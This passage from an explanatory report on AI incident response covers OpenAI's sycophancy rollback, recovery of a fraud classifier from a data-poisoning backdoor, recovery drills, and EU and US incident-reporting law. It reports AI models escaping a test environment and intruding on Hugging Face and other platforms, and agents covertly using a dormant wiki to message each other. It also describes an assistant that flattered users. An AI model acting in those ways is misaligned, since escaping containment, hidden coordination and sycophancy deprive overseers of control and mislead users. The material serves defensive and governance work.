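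OpenAI found no serious problem in its standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was particularly weak evidence because users' approval had helped cause the problem.

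| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The rollback ended about four days after the full release, and OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to restore the old model. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. The prompt was more useful here than it would be against an attacker, because nobody was trying to get around it.

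A conventional response plan might not have treated this as an incident. NIST's definition centres on threats to information systems and violations of law or security policy, and an authorised team had released this update through the normal process. OWASP's broader definition includes harm from an AI system's own behaviour. One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer as a result. The payments company should use a similarly broad definition, so that serious complaints about the assistant reach someone who can withdraw it.

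OpenAI said that behaviour problems could now block a release, even when the evidence comes from testers' judgement and the metrics are good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try some updates first with volunteers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future. Those announcements should help users and support staff trace a change in behaviour to its cause.

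### Recovering the fraud classifier

OpenAI could return to its previous model because the problem began with one known release. The start of a poisoning attack is harder to date. Suppose the payments company releases fraud classifiers on days 0, 7, 14 and 21. From day 3, a fraud ring gets 20 mislabelled payments a day into the training data, all with the same unusual purchase reference. An investigator discovers these payments on day 24.

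| Release | Known poisoned records in its training data | Status on day 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | Last clean version, now 24 days old |
| Day 7 | 80 | Suspect |
| Day 14 | 220 | Suspect |
| Day 21 | 360 | Suspect and in production |

The company should treat all three releases after the clean one as suspect, because it knows about only one trigger and testing can't rule out others. That includes the day 7 version, even though it is a week newer than the clean one and may have learned nothing from 80 records.

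If the registry had kept only the three newest versions, it would have deleted the day 0 release on day 21. The company should therefore keep old versions for much longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. Storing a year of weekly classifiers is probably cheap.

The company can now roll back the model, use fixed rules instead of a model, or retrain on cleaned data. To compare these options, suppose it processes one million payments a day, including 2,000 fraudulent ones that average $100 each. The other figures are also invented.

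| Option | Ready in | Fraud missed per day | Legitimate payments blocked per day | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the day 21 version | Already live | 400, plus 1,000 payments that use the backdoor | 2,000 | The ring can send more |
| Roll back to day 0 | 30 minutes | 520 | 2,000 | The poisoning may have begun before day 3 |
| Use rules without a model | 1 hour, if the rules already exist | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fraudsters can learn the rules |
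| Retrain on cleaned data | 4 days | 400 | 2,000 | The cleaning may miss some records |

Retraining gives the best result but takes four days, and the company needs protection in the meantime. Compared with a clean, up-to-date classifier, the day 0 version lets through 120 more fraudulent payments a day, worth $12,000, while rules let through 600 more, worth $60,000, and block 8,000 more legitimate payments. Keeping the poisoned version costs $100,000 a day and could cost far more.

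Rollback is therefore the best temporary choice if the day 0 version is really clean. Let q be the probability that it contains the backdoor too. Ignoring the cost of blocked customers, rollback and rules cost the same when:

12,000 + 100,000q = 60,000

q = 0.48

The company should prefer rollback unless it thinks there is almost an even chance that the day 0 version is poisoned. That threshold would fall to about 10 percent if the ring could send 5,000 payments a day through the backdoor. If the company rolls back, it can reduce the risk by adding a rule that sends every payment with the known reference to an investigator. It would still be exposed if the ring had planted a second trigger.

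While the old version runs, the company can prepare its replacement:

1. Pause the training run due on day 28, which would otherwise produce a fourth poisoned version. Copy the datasets, the label history and all four models before anyone corrects a record.

2. Look for an earlier start. Investigators should search for payments linked to the ring's accounts, devices and merchants from well before day 3. If they find poisoned records from before day 0, they have to treat the day 0 version as suspect and look for an older one.

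3. Clean the data. Removing everything since day 3 would be simple, but the new model would know little more about recent fraud than the day 0 version. Removing only payments with the known reference might leave other poisoned records behind. A reasonable compromise is to remove everything linked to the ring, including payments that the poisoned versions approved and nobody disputed.

4. Train from fresh starting weights on clean machines. Some teams save time by starting each weekly run from the previous week's weights. That could carry the backdoor into the new model even if the data is now clean.

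5. Check that the poisoned records caused the problem. Engineers can train the day 21 version again, once with the records and once without them, keeping everything else the same. The weights will differ, so they should compare how the two models treat payments with the trigger. If both approve them, the cleaning missed something or the backdoor came from elsewhere.

6. Test the new model on payments whose labels investigators have checked, because the usual test data may be poisoned too. Then run it beside the day 0 version for a day without letting it block anything, and examine the payments on which the two disagree.

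Before the new version goes live, the company also has to change how undisputed payments enter the training data, or the ring can start again the same day. Nelson and colleagues likewise recommend fixing the root cause before returning a restored system to production. The release gate should also reject the three suspect versions so that nobody restores one by mistake during the next incident.

### Rehearsing the recovery

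Nelson and colleagues give exercises a high priority and suggest including important suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing a scenario every quarter, holding practical drills that measure response times, and simulating attacks such as data poisoning. These recommendations don't show how much faster a team recovers after practice. Most of the tasks below come from the incidents at LiteLLM and OpenAI, which are better evidence of what can go wrong. The time limits are suggestions for the payments company.

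| Task | Time limit | Reason to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who may replace the classifier, at night and without company e-mail | 15 minutes | Attackers disrupted the public discussion of the LiteLLM malware |
| Restore a named old version and check its scores on fixed test payments | 1 hour | OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore a version it already had |
| Find every machine that installed a named package on a given day | 4 hours | LiteLLM's search scripts stopped before the packages were offline |
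| Replace every credential on one training machine | 1 day | Trivy's stolen token still worked after three weeks |
| Find every model trained on a set of planted records | 1 day | A poisoned model can have a valid signature |

The company should do these tasks with real systems wherever it safely can. A drill might uncover problems with restoring the day 0 classifier that a discussion would miss. For example, the classifier may need an input field the payment system no longer sends, or a container image that someone has deleted. The company should also test the fallback rules in a drill, because they may be too slow for a full day's payments.

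For the planted-record task, an engineer who isn't taking part can add 200 harmless, marked payments to copies of several old datasets and train a few test models on them. The team then has to identify the affected models, choose the newest clean model and stop the next training run. The engineer knows the right answers, so the company can count the models the team misses and measure how long the team takes.

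A reviewer should ask for the results of the last two rehearsals, including the failures and the date each one was fixed. The reviewer can then pick an old classifier and ask the person on call to restore it in the test environment, without help from the engineer who trained it.

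## Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents

While engineers contain an attack and restore a clean model, someone else at the payments company has to work out who must be told. Whether the law requires a report depends mainly on who made the affected system, whether it is on the market, and what harm the incident caused. Much of this law is new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own mandates.

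### Who must report, to whom and by when

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software products supplied in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. This duty covers products they no longer support, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they don't have to search old products for problems. Manufacturers report once, through a platform that sends the report to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) describes the platform's launch in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

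The EU AI Act has separate rules for reporting "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, and general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the largest ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

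| Law and status in December 2026 | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaws; in force | Manufacturers of digital products | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the product | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incidents; in force | The same | An incident with a severe effect on the product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | The same |
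| AI Act, Article 73; in force, but see below | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| AI Act, Article 55; in force | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
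| SB 53; in force | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

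Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers few systems or none so far. In July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which left the reporting duty in place but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Once those rules apply, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* will bar a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. The article also allows an incomplete first report, so the provider can send a short notice and then begin repairs.

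According to the governor's memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer that investigates for three weeks before deciding could therefore report later than it would in California, where the 15-day period starts at discovery.

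### Incidents that fall between the laws

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test, might not have required a report under state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

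Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, since the intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. They also object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without an investigation, although reports are supposed to supply that kind of information. Even a mandatory report may contain little information. The California text on CounselStack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

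It is also uncertain whether EU law requires companies to report incidents involving **internal models**. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was never released. The Cyber Resilience Act won't necessarily fill this gap because, as Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting*, a problem confined to internal systems counts only if it could compromise products in use.

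A hosted model that customers reach only through a website generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because the customer doesn't receive a product. But the Act covers an online service that an app or device needs in order to work. The same flaw could therefore require a report if customers used the model through its maker's app, but not if they used it in a browser.

The duty to report a flaw in a downloadable library depends on who publishes it. Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a company can count as a manufacturer even if it gives its software away. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Act calls stewards, will have to report only "once applicable", according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. A volunteer who publishes a library as a hobby has no such duty. The duty also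 depends on whether the flaw has been exploited. Without reliable evidence of an attack, the new rules would not have required Hugging Face to report the transformers flaw that it was slow to announce.

A **behavioural flaw** may not fall under any of these laws. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. TNW reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived. If the payments company's assistant gave thousands of customers poor advice without causing serious harm, the company probably wouldn't have to report it to any authority in the table.

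### Arguments for and against mandatory reporting

Arnold and Llerena argue for mandatory reporting mainly because AI companies know far more about their models' risks than governments do and may prefer not to disclose a serious failure. Reports also let other companies learn from incidents they didn't experience. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the aims of reporting.

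Early warning is easiest to justify for a flaw in shared software. Suppose ten companies run the same model gateway and an attacker uses a flaw in it to break into one of them. If that company tells the gateway's maker, and the maker reports the flaw the next day, the other nine may have time to isolate their servers. This works only if the warning reaches those nine companies, but the Cyber Resilience Act platform sends it first to government teams.

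A collection of reports about unpatched flaws could help attackers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the EU's new registry "an extraordinary target". The first warning can leave out technical details, which limits what a thief could learn, and ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the receiving team may delay passing a report on in exceptional cases. But a delay doesn't protect reports already in the platform from a break-in.

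Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. The Commission says reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes officials may share them with the legislature and other agencies. Neither protection gives a company immunity if its report reveals that it broke the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for violations that include supplying incomplete information. These fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

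Early reports can also be wrong. LiteLLM, for example, greatly understated how long its compromised packages had been available. Staged deadlines help, provided the first report separates what the company has confirmed from what it still suspects. Reporting still adds work, often for the people trying to stop the attack.

Badly designed reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a formal risk assessment triggers a report, a developer has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly. They suggest minimum requirements for assessments and regular reports for less urgent events.

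A 24-hour warning makes sense for an exploited flaw because other users are in danger while the maker is still gathering facts. For strange behaviour in a test that harmed nobody, a detailed report a few weeks later would probably be more useful than an early warning, as long as the law required one.

### Voluntary sharing and what stays hidden

Companies can also share information when no law requires it. CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies can send the agency information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with it. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, runs an AI incident-sharing scheme in which organisations submit reports and a trusted group receives anonymised versions. In the EU, anyone can voluntarily report a flaw in a digital product, according to the European Parliament's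 summary of the Cyber Resilience Act.

Public databases mostly collect incidents that have already reached the news, so they can't show how many there are. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically and summarises them with AI. It has at least three entries for the Hugging Face intrusion. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says that no customer data was stolen, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions data exfiltration and four other platforms. The third entry is OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The AI Incident Database groups 12 reports about the intrusion under one incident number. Counting each entry or report as a separate incident would overstate the number recorded, although both databases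 miss incidents that stay private.

There is no reliable estimate of how much stays private, but recent cases suggest that it could be a lot. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or regulators, found the agents on the German wiki, and TNW cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company spoke publicly. Anthropic discovered three intrusions by its models only when it searched old test runs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking both companies in November 2026 how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. These cases all involve leading AI developers, and even less is known about ordinary companies that deploy models.

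### A leak discovered on Monday morning

Suppose the payments company learns at 09:00 on a Monday that an attacker exploited its model gateway and made the support assistant leak customer records. The company holds an EU payment licence and bought the gateway from a commercial supplier. The laws that matter most here are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial companies. Neither is in the earlier table.

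| Deadline | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Monday, as soon as possible | Record when and how the company learned of the leak. Tell the gateway's supplier. Decide whether this is a "major" incident under DORA |
| 24 hours: Tuesday 09:00 | If the incident is major, send the first DORA report to the financial supervisor within four hours of that decision, and normally no later than this time. Check whether contracts with banks and card networks require notice |
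| 72 hours: Thursday 09:00 | Notify the data-protection authority unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, tell the affected customers without undue delay |
| 15 days: Tuesday, two weeks later | Check that all affected customers have heard, correct earlier reports, and decide what to share voluntarily |

Classifying the incident as major under DORA can bring the first deadline forward. If the company does so at 13:00 on Monday, its first report is due at 17:00 that day. The second is due 72 hours after the company sends the first, and the final report is due a month after the second.

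The supplier has its own deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the payments company calls at 11:00 on Monday with reliable evidence of the attack, the supplier's early warning is due at 11:00 on Tuesday and its full notification at 11:00 on Thursday. The payments company should send enough detail for the supplier to confirm the flaw but leave out customers' records.

The company probably won't know by Thursday how many people the leak affected. The GDPR lets it notify in stages, so it can give an estimate and explain what it is still checking. Logs that link each answer to a customer's records will make that estimate much more accurate.

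None of the laws in the earlier table clearly requires the payments company itself to report:

- The Cyber Resilience Act binds the gateway's supplier. The company might also have a duty if customers use the assistant through its own mobile app, because the Act may treat the assistant's server as part of the app. Its lawyers should settle this in advance, since the first warning would be due on Tuesday at 09:00.
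- Article 73 doesn't apply because an ordinary support assistant isn't a high-risk system, quite apart from the postponement.
- Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply because the company hasn't developed one of the very large models they cover.

The company still has to report the same leak to at least two authorities if the incident is major under DORA and puts customers at risk. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for several EU reporting regimes, including DORA and the GDPR. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, companies would start using it 18 months after the new rules enter into force, or up to 24 months if the Commission finds the entry point isn't yet reliable or secure enough.

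A reviewer can rehearse the reporting process with the person on call, who should be able to find the right contacts, log in to the supervisor's reporting system and draft a notice within an hour. The reviewer should also ask to see the last incident the company decided not to report, with the reasons and the decision-maker's name.
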